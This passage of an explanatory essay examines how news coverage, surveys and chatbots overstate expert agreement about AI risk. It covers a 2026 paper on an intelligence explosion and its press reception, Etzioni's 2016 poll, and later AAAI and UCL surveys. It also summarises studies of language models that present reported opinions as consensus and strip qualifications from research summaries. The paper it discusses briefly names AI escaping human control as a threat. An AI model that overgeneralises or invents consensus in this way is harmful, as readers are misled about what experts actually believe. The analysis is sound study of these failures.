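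The forecast also depended on METR's measurement being right, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Mowshowitz, who shares much of the authors' concern, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Lifland had just warned that humanity might no longer be "in control" in 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reprinted a complaint about such warnings from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". Roon wrote that some people use the phrase to mean extinction and others use it to mean something much milder.

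### What the paper claims

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, wrote for policymakers about the automation of AI research and development (R&D). They make a chain of conditional claims:

| If | Then | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028 | "Some tentative extrapolations" |
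| AI reaches expert level at today's running costs | One company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers | An estimate of 2 million to 200 million |
| AI automates all AI R&D, and no bottleneck slows it | Progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years | "Uncertainty is substantial" |
| An intelligence explosion happens | AI could outpace society's defences, escape human control or help a few people seize power | "These potential impacts are uncertain" |

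The mid-2028 date comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024, but initially doubled about every seven. Suppose that AI could manage tasks of 16 hours when the paper appeared, 21 months before the end of June 2028 (the starting figure is invented):

- doubling every three months: 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 hours, about a year of work
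- doubling every seven months: 16 × 2³ = 128 hours, about three weeks of work

Only the faster trend produces projects lasting months.

The third claim depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues write λ for how strongly progress responds to labour and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ ÷ β is called *r*. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research labour. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. From another team's estimates for three subfields of AI, they take averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of software quality then speeds up progress by this factor:

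2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31

Each doubling therefore takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent ranges for *r* in a note at the end, and two of the three extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. At 0.73, with β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21 per cent longer than the last. They also suspect that past growth in computing power has inflated the estimates, though they list other factors that could make the true value higher.

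The 2026 paper names four frictions that might prevent an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. The limited data on computing power suggest that software advances alone could not cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they must. The paper concludes that the path to an explosion is consistent with the evidence but gives no probability for it, and the abstract acknowledges "much uncertainty".

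However, the abstract makes a stronger claim about automation than the body does. It says AI is "on track" to automate most, and perhaps all, of this research in the next few years. The body says the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken "seriously" and gives the 2028 date tentatively, so a journalist who read only the abstract would have missed the weaker version.

### From "far from certain" to two years

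In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under the label "Reality check", he reported that Chan and colleagues consider one "far from certain", and he named the main frictions. This later passage is correct and contradicts his earlier claim. Chan and colleagues also wrote that the window for action may close once an explosion begins, but Olson's headline changes the condition to AI beginning to improve itself, and by their account AI already does much of the work of building its successors.

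The Next Web's report kept more of the original wording. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) wrote that automation "could" set off an intelligence explosion, attributed the mid-2028 date to "some tentative extrapolations", and noted that the authors were writing in a personal capacity. Exame also kept the date tentative, though it warned in its headline that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable in the coming years. The paper's timeframe of a few years applies to automation, which might or might not lead to an explosion.

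In South Korea's iNews24, 정 (2026) reported in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the researchers thought AI could, within two years, automate most projects lasting months. The article fairly rounds 21 months to two years, and it keeps "could" and the condition that the trend continues. But it makes the date firmer by presenting a tentative extrapolation as the shared judgement of 22 people and mentioning none of the frictions. In the headline, scholars warn of a "threat to humanity", and the first paragraph mentions extinction. Chan and colleagues mention extinction once, as an extreme result of losing control, alongside humanity's "marginalization".

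The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan works, instead changed the source of the forecast from extrapolations to experts. On its web page for *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI wrote that "some experts think" AI could fully automate AI R&D within a few years. The Greek site InfoCom used nearly the same sentence in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) and credited its account of the frictions to Axios. The article is among the more careful ones, but its writer apparently assembled it from two summaries.

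| Report | Likelihood of an explosion | Date for automation | Condition kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson (Axios) | "Will", then "far from certain" | None | Frictions don't prevent it |
| Stan (The Next Web) | "Could" | Mid-2028, tentative | Trends continue (implied by "extrapolations") |
| Exame | Pace "could" become uncontrollable | Mid-2028, tentative | Trends continue (implied by "extrapolations") |
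| 정 (iNews24) | Could happen | Within two years | Trends continue |
| InfoCom | Uncertain | The next few years, according to "some experts" | Frictions don't prevent it |

Two retellings of a Guardian article make the same subtler change. MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), in Russian, and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, in Romanian, both report that the authors consider automated R&D the "most likely" source of an explosion. Chan and colleagues wrote that software advances deserve particular attention in the near term because they feed back into research faster than new hardware does. That is a reason to study the software route first, but it doesn't imply that an explosion is likely by any route.

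### What it means that rivals wrote it together

The authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan adds that Dawn Song, who is listed under her university, is also a vice-president at Meta. Competitors rarely write policy papers together, and this one recommends reporting rules and outside auditors that would apply first to companies like theirs. That makes the paper hard to dismiss as one company's marketing, though the leading companies may share interests.

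Co-authors can usually change a text before signing it, whereas most people who sign an open letter can only accept or refuse it. But 22 people with different forecasts can most easily agree on words such as "could" and "warrants serious further attention", which, like the 2023 statement on extinction, commit nobody to a probability. The co-authors may also want different things from the paper. One may hope for a slowdown, and another for clear rules that allow the work to continue. A third may worry mainly about governments, since the paper warns that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. These motives are guesses, but the text is compatible with all of them.

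The 22 authors' agreement is also not independent confirmation of the evidence, because the paper cites earlier work by several of them, including Pachocki, Clark, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek. This is normal in a specialised field, and the crucial estimates of *r* come from outsiders. The note explaining the mid-2028 date refers readers to AI 2027, whose authors have also extrapolated METR's measurements. A reporter who cites AI 2027 and the paper as two groups of experts reaching the same conclusion would be counting much of the same data twice.

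HotNews.ro notes that Yann LeCun did not take part, unlike Hinton and Bengio, the other two researchers whom journalists call the "godfathers of AI". A headline about worried "godfathers" omits that LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe at effectively zero.

### A few alarmed voices

In November 2026 Mother Jones opened an article with quotations from Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom it called some of the "most alarmed and influential voices" in AI safety. Christiano saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

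The magazine then said that the six-month scenario "remains an outlier". According to the article, the consensus even among people who fear such disasters is that they are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, and are not inevitable. It added that this community is small, with Cotra and Christiano married to each other, and that outsiders dispute many of its premises. Few other reports distinguish so clearly between the most alarmed individuals, the community around them and everyone else.

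The article still doesn't support the word "consensus", because it cites no survey of the AI safety community. Mowshowitz's view fits the description, since he considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity loses control of its future in 2027. But one blogger's agreement is weak evidence of consensus, and the AI Futures authors had just moved much closer to the short end of the range.

Mother Jones also shortened Kokotajlo's post. It printed his remark that the explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", then an ellipsis, then his statement that he was "scared, sad, and angry". In the full post, which Mowshowitz reprints, the omitted sentences refer to METR's report and include the words "If they're right". The article did convey doubt later, explaining that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence and that OpenAI, using a similar measure, had found only a small increase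 in the speed of its progress.

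## Agreement overstated by those who play the risk down

People who consider the danger exaggerated have also claimed more agreement among experts than their evidence shows. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but his poll had asked them only when they expected superintelligence to arrive. In 2025 some journalists reported doubts about one route to AGI as a rejection of the goal itself. In an older case, a newspaper instead overstated concern by putting a headline about worried scientists on a report about a largely sceptical panel.

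### One question about a date

Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI when MIT Technology Review published his article on 20 September 2016. He was responding to *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI might arrive came from surveys of researchers, and offered his own survey.

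According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows, who are mostly senior, in March 2016. The only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent, which is more than twice that of any AI Impacts survey discussed above. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years". Six people (7.5 per cent) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) chose "never".

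The article's subtitle, which Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, quote in their reply, promised something else:

| Question | Poll | Etzioni's title and subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it? | AAAI fellows | "Experts", "the people who should really know" |
| How many of whom? | 74 of 80 chose "more than 25 years" or "never" | All but a "few" |
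| How likely? | No question about risk | Few believe there is a threat |
| What outcome? | Superintelligence arrives | AI threatens humanity |
| By when? | After 25 years, or never | No date |
| On what condition? | None stated | None stated |

Etzioni drew the headline's conclusion from the poll by calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He could then group the 54 people who expected superintelligence after 2041 with the 20 who never expected it, and count 92.5 per cent of respondents as experts who saw no threat. Only the 20 gave an answer that ruled out a threat from superintelligence, and even they could have been worried about weaker systems.

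Suppose one fellow gave superintelligence a 40 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, a 50 per cent chance of arriving later and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. Suppose also that this fellow thought it would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it came. The best single answer to the poll would be "more than 25 years", but the overall risk would be:

(0.4 + 0.5) × 0.1 = 9 per cent

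Etzioni's method counts this person among those who see no threat, although 9 per cent is higher than the median answer to most of the AI Impacts questions about extinction.

Stuart Russell considered superintelligence dangerous, but because he had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, Etzioni's article counted him among those who didn't. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine. They pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't require superintelligence to be close, and that Bostrom himself thought the experts he surveyed gave too little weight to late dates. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also saw no conflict between Etzioni's poll and Bostrom's survey, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date for a 50% chance of even human-level AI more than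 25 years away.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll but less careful with their own evidence. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That majority includes anyone who gave 14 per cent to a mildly bad outcome and 1 per cent to catastrophe, and Dafoe and Russell didn't say how many of the 100 had replied. They also joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". The 75 per cent had said when they expected it, which is a weaker claim than calling it inevitable.

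Both articles have also carried other titles. AI Impacts, which consulted them in 2019, lists the reply as "Yes, the Experts Are Worried", which makes the kind of claim about experts that its two authors were objecting to. The present title has "We", so the authors speak only for themselves. Etzioni's article appears as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is softer than the original but still attributes to experts an opinion about threats that nobody had asked them for. Editors often write headlines, so the authors may not have chosen any of these.

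Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that statements about AI risk should be based on data, and that his article had offered a "unique" set. He didn't explain how answers to a question about dates could be data about risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, called the response constructive. It also described Dafoe as one of its research associates, which the magazine's note on him hadn't mentioned.

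Later writers changed the poll's findings in smaller ways. Nature World News (2016) kept the number of respondents and the 25 years, but reported that most respondents thought superintelligence would not come "in the foreseeable future". That phrase was Etzioni's interpretation, not one of the poll's answers. AI Impacts begins its otherwise careful page on the poll by saying that Etzioni surveyed 193 fellows and that 67 per cent "of them" expected superintelligence in more than 25 years. The 54 people who gave that answer were 28 per cent of the 193.

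### One worry per researcher

A team at University College London drew a similar conclusion from a question about priorities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and about 3 per cent of the 3,718 replies named existential risk.

People can be concerned about many things but name only one as their greatest worry. The fuller account, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that no worry dominated. Malicious use, the most common, appeared in 10.6 per cent of replies, and bias appeared in 4.5 per cent. The reasoning in Karanam's title would imply that more than 95 per cent of researchers are unconcerned about bias, yet almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider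 how AI affects different groups.

The ranking also depends on how finely the team sorted the replies. The team counted existential risk (3.4 per cent) separately from "alignment and control" (4.0), "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0). Together they come to at most 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. The true figure is probably lower, because one reply could fall into several categories and some remarks about advanced AI expressed interest more than fear. Karanam acknowledged further down that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group was worried about control.

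The 3 per cent is compatible with the much wider concern that Grace and colleagues found when they asked about extinction directly. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The 3 per cent is also a share of researchers, whereas the AI Impacts median of 5 per cent is a probability.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides uncertainty and diversity. Their own survey has a larger sample but a lower response rate. They emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but this counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, and only 5,318 (5.3 per cent) finished it. They warn against reading too much into the results and assume some self-selection. Their abstract fairly says that 3 per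 cent of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but the question in Karanam's headline was whether researchers were "concerned", which is not what the abstract describes.

### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

Etzioni and Russell both sat on the panel for a report on the future of AI research, which AAAI (2025) published in March. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, wrote the report with 24 other researchers, and it includes a survey of the wider community. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. More than half were in North America. The introduction doesn't give the number of people AAAI invited, so readers can't work out a response rate.

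In the finding that journalists quoted most, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That may be 76 per cent of a group smaller than the full 475, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them.

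TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* shows that an accurate headline was possible, although the article also found "growing skepticism", which a single survey can't measure. Others made the finding stronger:

- Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* changed "unlikely" to "will not be sufficient". It also attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds", a mistake that AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) avoided by describing the 24-member panel and the community's feedback separately.
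- Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* put "dead end" in quotation marks, but nobody quoted in the article uses the phrase.
- Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, has the same "dead end" in the headline above a correct account of the question.
- Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported in her headline that 76 per cent of researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". They had doubted a method of reaching it.

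A method can be insufficient on its own without being a dead end. Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents saw current AI this way. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 76.9 per cent rated it very important to integrate machine learning with older, logic-based techniques, which would make little sense if they considered machine learning a dead end.

Live Science also narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models. The narrower claim follows, since anyone who doubts that any current approach will scale to AGI must also doubt that language models will, but readers don't learn that the doubts were broader. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* quoted the survey's words exactly, but in a discussion of extinction, where those words address only part of the question.

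For the danger from AGI, it matters whether anyone builds it, whereas the survey asked about one way of building it. A respondent might give scaling a 20 per cent chance of success and, if it fails, give new methods a 50 per cent chance of succeeding later this century:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

A researcher could call scaling "unlikely" to produce AGI and still expect AGI by other means. Many researchers may hold both views, since 51 per cent of respondents to the University College London survey agreed that AGI is "inevitable". Doubts about scaling do weaken the case for alarm about the next few years, because inventing new methods may take time, but they have little bearing on dangers that don't require AGI, such as cyberattacks.

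Russell told Live Science that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive", but the ethics and safety chapter he co-chaired in the AAAI report describes AI's risks as "more urgent". It also says that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong objectives, because it is hard to specify the right ones. Gizmodo quoted the report's remark that researchers "prioritize safety", which most of the "dead end" coverage left out. That remark rests partly on a question in which 77 per cent preferred designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly, which is weak evidence because few people would object to acceptable risk.

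Some of the coverage is now out of date. Live Science described benchmark scores as reaching a plateau and GPT-5 as a rumoured model that had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete have continued to rise quickly. A reader who took "dead end" to mean that progress was about to stop would have been badly misled.

It is harder to settle whether the respondents were wrong, because they gave no date and were judging AGI, not progress in general. Part of the improvement came from reasoning models, which use more computing power on each question, and respondents might disagree about whether that is a new approach or the scaling of a current one. Some researchers still have similar doubts. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* reports on a later study whose authors consider language models "clearly part of the AGI picture"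 but think scaling alone is unlikely to fix their failures of reasoning. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But a journalist who cites the 76 per cent today should give the survey's date, because the respondents answered before most of this progress and may have changed their minds.

### Worried scientists at Asilomar

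AAAI convened an earlier panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. It had 25 members, again including Etzioni, and AAAI lists 19 who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The panel's task included reviewing concerns about losing human control of intelligent machines. The chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported that the participants were largely sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

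The New York Times brought the panel to the public in July with *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). The article opened with robots that recharge themselves and computer viruses that nobody can stop, and described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed". Further down, in a passage still available in a blog's excerpt, it reported that they "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences". Horvitz compared technologists' ideas to religion, a remark that the Slashdot user Strudelkugel called the "money quote".

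The words "Scientists Worry" in the headline were accurate, because the researchers were concerned that further advances could disrupt society and have dangerous consequences. But the worry in the headline was about machines more intelligent than people, which most of the researchers had played down. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, complained that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

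The headline "Scientists Dismiss Superintelligence" would also have been wrong. The same post reports a conversation with panel member David McAllester, who thought machines could out-think humans within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. McAllester chaired the panel's focus group on the pace of AI and concerns about control. The newspaper's word "generally" allowed for dissent like his, but shortening the finding to "the panel rejected the idea" leaves it out.

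The panel's scepticism is also 17 years old. Horvitz, who chaired the panel, wrote the 2026 paper with 21 others to urge governments to prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. He may still think one unlikely, but the paper expresses much more concern than the panel did, so a writer who cites the Asilomar panel as what AI experts believe now may misrepresent even its chairman.

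## Language models that report an agreement people do not have

Readers can now ask a chatbot what experts think about AI risk instead of relying on a journalist or a campaigner. In November 2026 a researcher asked 241 language models one survey question about extinction, and their answers varied far less than those of the human researchers who had answered it earlier. In other tests, models often dropped qualifications when they summarised research, and sometimes presented reported opinions as a consensus.

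### One question, 241 models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word. Julian Kauk, who works at the University of Jena, reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to systems from many companies, in this case 33. Each model gave a probability, a range it was 90 per cent confident about, the likeliest cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk sent every request five times and averaged the results:

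| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median (per cent) | 5 | 10 |
| Mean (per cent) | 16.2 | 10.2 |
| Middle 90 per cent of answers | 0 to 70 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 23.0 | 4.6 |

The models' median estimate of the risk is higher than the researchers', but their mean is lower, so a writer could report a difference in either direction. The difference in spread is much clearer. The researchers' standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average, is five times as large as the models'.

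Averaging makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are, because each researcher answered only once. Kauk reports that differences between models and settings account for 54 per cent of the variation in single answers, and the other 46 per cent arises when the same model answers again. Averaging five runs cuts that second part to a fifth, so the standard deviation of single answers would be roughly:

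4.6 ÷ √(0.54 + 0.46 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.8

That is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

Estimates from models released from 5 March 2026 onwards were closer together than those from earlier models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 against 5.5, but were no higher. Estimates differed more by price than by release date. In Kauk's statistical model, the estimate is 7.0 per cent for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and 13.2 per cent for one priced at $16. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate but raised the top of its range. In 88 per cent of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

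Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and suggests that models may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". One piece of evidence is that 18 per cent of the 3,210 explanations contain a word such as "survey", "poll", "expert" or "researcher". This measure is rough because it would count a model that correctly wrote "experts disagree widely" and would miss one that drew on a poll without mentioning it.

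The abstract warns that the answers "are not independent judgments", but the paper's title gives only the 10 per cent figure. A headline writer could easily turn the title into "AI puts its own chance of wiping us out at one in ten", which also leaves out the possibility of disempowerment.

### How a repeated number comes back

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a very large amount of text. If many passages about AI and extinction contain the figure 10 per cent, the model becomes more likely to produce that figure. It can do so without citing any of those passages, so the reader doesn't learn whether the figure came from a survey, an interview or a headline.

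Claims like these are still being repeated. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the "median view" of researchers surveyed by AI Impacts is that there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all" if people keep developing it. The figure matches the median reported from AI Impacts' latest survey, but that median also covers severe disempowerment. A future model trained on this article may learn to associate the figure with extinction alone.

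The same process can also hide the spread of opinion. Suppose 241 students each read the researchers' 1,321 answers and summed them up in one number. The students' numbers would probably be close together, even though the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. This would show that the students summarise in similar ways, not that the researchers agree. If Kauk is right that the models' figure reflects an average of what people have written, the models' agreement is likewise no evidence that people agree.

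Someone who reads "10 per cent" in a news story and asks a chatbot to check it may therefore count two sources when there is only one. Asking more chatbots helps little. By the formula for estimates that depend on one another, and with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between any two models' errors, 241 models are worth:

241 ÷ (1 + 240 × 0.5) ≈ 2 independent estimates

The true correlation is unknown, but many of the 241 are versions of the same company's model, and different companies train on much of the same text.

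Kauk's data fit this explanation but don't establish it. A model that repeated the survey result for this question would answer 5 per cent, the median, or 16 per cent, the mean. Ten per cent is the researchers' median for the question that specifies human inability to control AI as the cause. The models may have mixed up the two results, or picked up the 10 per cent figure from the many articles that quote it.

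Another possible explanation is the prompt. The survey question was unchanged, but it was followed by the list of four causes, one of which was the "inherent difficulty in controlling agents far more intelligent than humans". The models received this list before they answered, while the people who answered the general question did not see one. The list may have moved the models towards the answer people give when the question mentions control. Kauk could test this by sending the question without the list, and the original calls cost only about $35 in total.

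Kauk proposes a stronger test, which is to train a model on text with published estimates removed and see whether it still answers 10 per cent. Only an organisation that trains models could do this. Kauk also hopes to repeat the survey as new models appear, but those models may have been trained on articles about the first result, which would make any later agreement harder to interpret.

The study is a preprint by one author, who used one English prompt and one interface and gave the models no web access. Many chatbots do search the web, so they might name the survey and report its spread, or they might repeat a headline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 assisted with the analysis, and Kauk has published the data and code, so others can at least check it.

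### What models leave out when they summarise

The largest relevant test of summaries concerns medicine and general science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

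- A statement about a stated number or group of people becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense, which describes the people studied, moves into the present.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

The first was the most common, and claims of agreement about AI risk tend to arise the same way. For example, "Half of the 162 people who answered" becomes "AI researchers believe". In one medical case, a paper had found that a drug at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The output from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

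Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. When asked simply for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 produced them in 89 cases and ChatGPT-4o in 65. When the request included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies, the numbers rose to 93 and 80. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this. Anthropic's Claude models were the main exception, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

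Human experts did better on the full articles. Summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, which specialists write for doctors, were about as cautious as the articles themselves. The abstract says that the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than these to contain broad generalisations, but the figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of chances. The same paper says that LLaMA 3.3's tendency to generalise was 39 times that of the abstracts, but the counts give:

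- ratio of chances: 89 ÷ 20 ≈ 4.5
- ratio of odds: (89 ÷ 11) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) ≈ 32

The researchers' figure of 39 is higher because they adjusted for other factors. A reporter who wrote "39 times more likely" would be repeating the paper accurately but exaggerating by a factor of about nine.

These experts set a strict standard for comparison, since press officers and headline writers may generalise far more than they do. The test also measured how widely a conclusion applied, not how certain it sounded. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broader claims still contained "may" or "suggests". A model's summary can therefore keep the word "could" and still attribute to a whole profession what 162 survey respondents said.

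*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that most of the models tested tended to make claims sound more certain when they rewrote them. In one example, a small model rephrased a tentative reading of a medical scan as a definite finding. When models rewrote medical texts repeatedly, the changes accumulated. With scientific texts, most of the change came in the first rewrite, so a single summary could cause most of it.

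A model may also work from an abstract that is less cautious than the full paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covers one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. The abstract of the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion is also firmer than the body, so a chatbot that can't open the full text would have only the firmer version.

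Abstracts in machine-learning research now contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, a drop of about 23 per cent, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed almost level. Authors may be using models that remove cautious words, or they may have changed their style for other reasons. Hedge words are also only a rough guide to how much doubt a text expresses, as Pei and Jurgens showed.

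*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening transcripts tended to remove conversational signs of doubt, while formal ones survived better. Much of the doubt in interviews about AI risk is conversational, such as Hinton's "If anything" or Amodei's "I really hate that term". If the same happens in English, a summary could report their percentages without their reluctance to give them.

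### Consensus in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test chatbots' answers to news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them.

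The 45 per cent figure covers many kinds of error, from outdated facts to missing links, so it does not measure how often chatbots invent agreement. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy. Confusion of opinion with fact, the category closest to an invented consensus, affected 6 per cent.

When asked about bird flu, Gemini referred to "current expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities". The BBC reports what health experts say but is not a health authority. Gemini also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's then leader, Viktor Orbán, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. Georgia's public broadcaster listed "fabricated or assumed consensus" among the faults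 that the chatbots' confident style hid.

A chatbot could also overstate agreement when it cites a news story about AI risk. If a newspaper quotes three worried researchers and the chatbot writes "according to the newspaper, experts warn", it attributes a broader claim to the newspaper than the newspaper made, and readers who trust the newspaper are more likely to believe that claim.

The broadcasters were judging how chatbots used their own journalism, and they have an interest in the result. The EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The journalists also told the chatbots to use their organisation's sources where possible, which may explain some of the false credits. But readers can judge the published examples for themselves, and the report also records improvement. In the BBC's own tests, answers with significant problems fell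 from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months, and answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models have since overtaken all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested and all those in the EBU study. Results from 2026 tests are mixed, and those tests mostly measure whether answers are true rather than whether they keep qualifications.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) offers the most encouraging evidence. With the ratings company NewsGuard, NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot that is asked why Ukraine bombed a monastery and replies that Russia did it might also object to the question "Why do all experts expect extinction?"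 A subtler error, such as "Half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent risk", would be harder to catch, because it contains a real survey result but attributes it to AI researchers in general instead of those who answered the survey.

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The subtitle of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* refers to a "confidence problem". According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the answers were usually right, but some changed from day to day, and the chatbots gave wrong answers in the same confident tone. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. Forum AI used its own model to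 grade the answers, so the figure depends on how well that model recognises errors.

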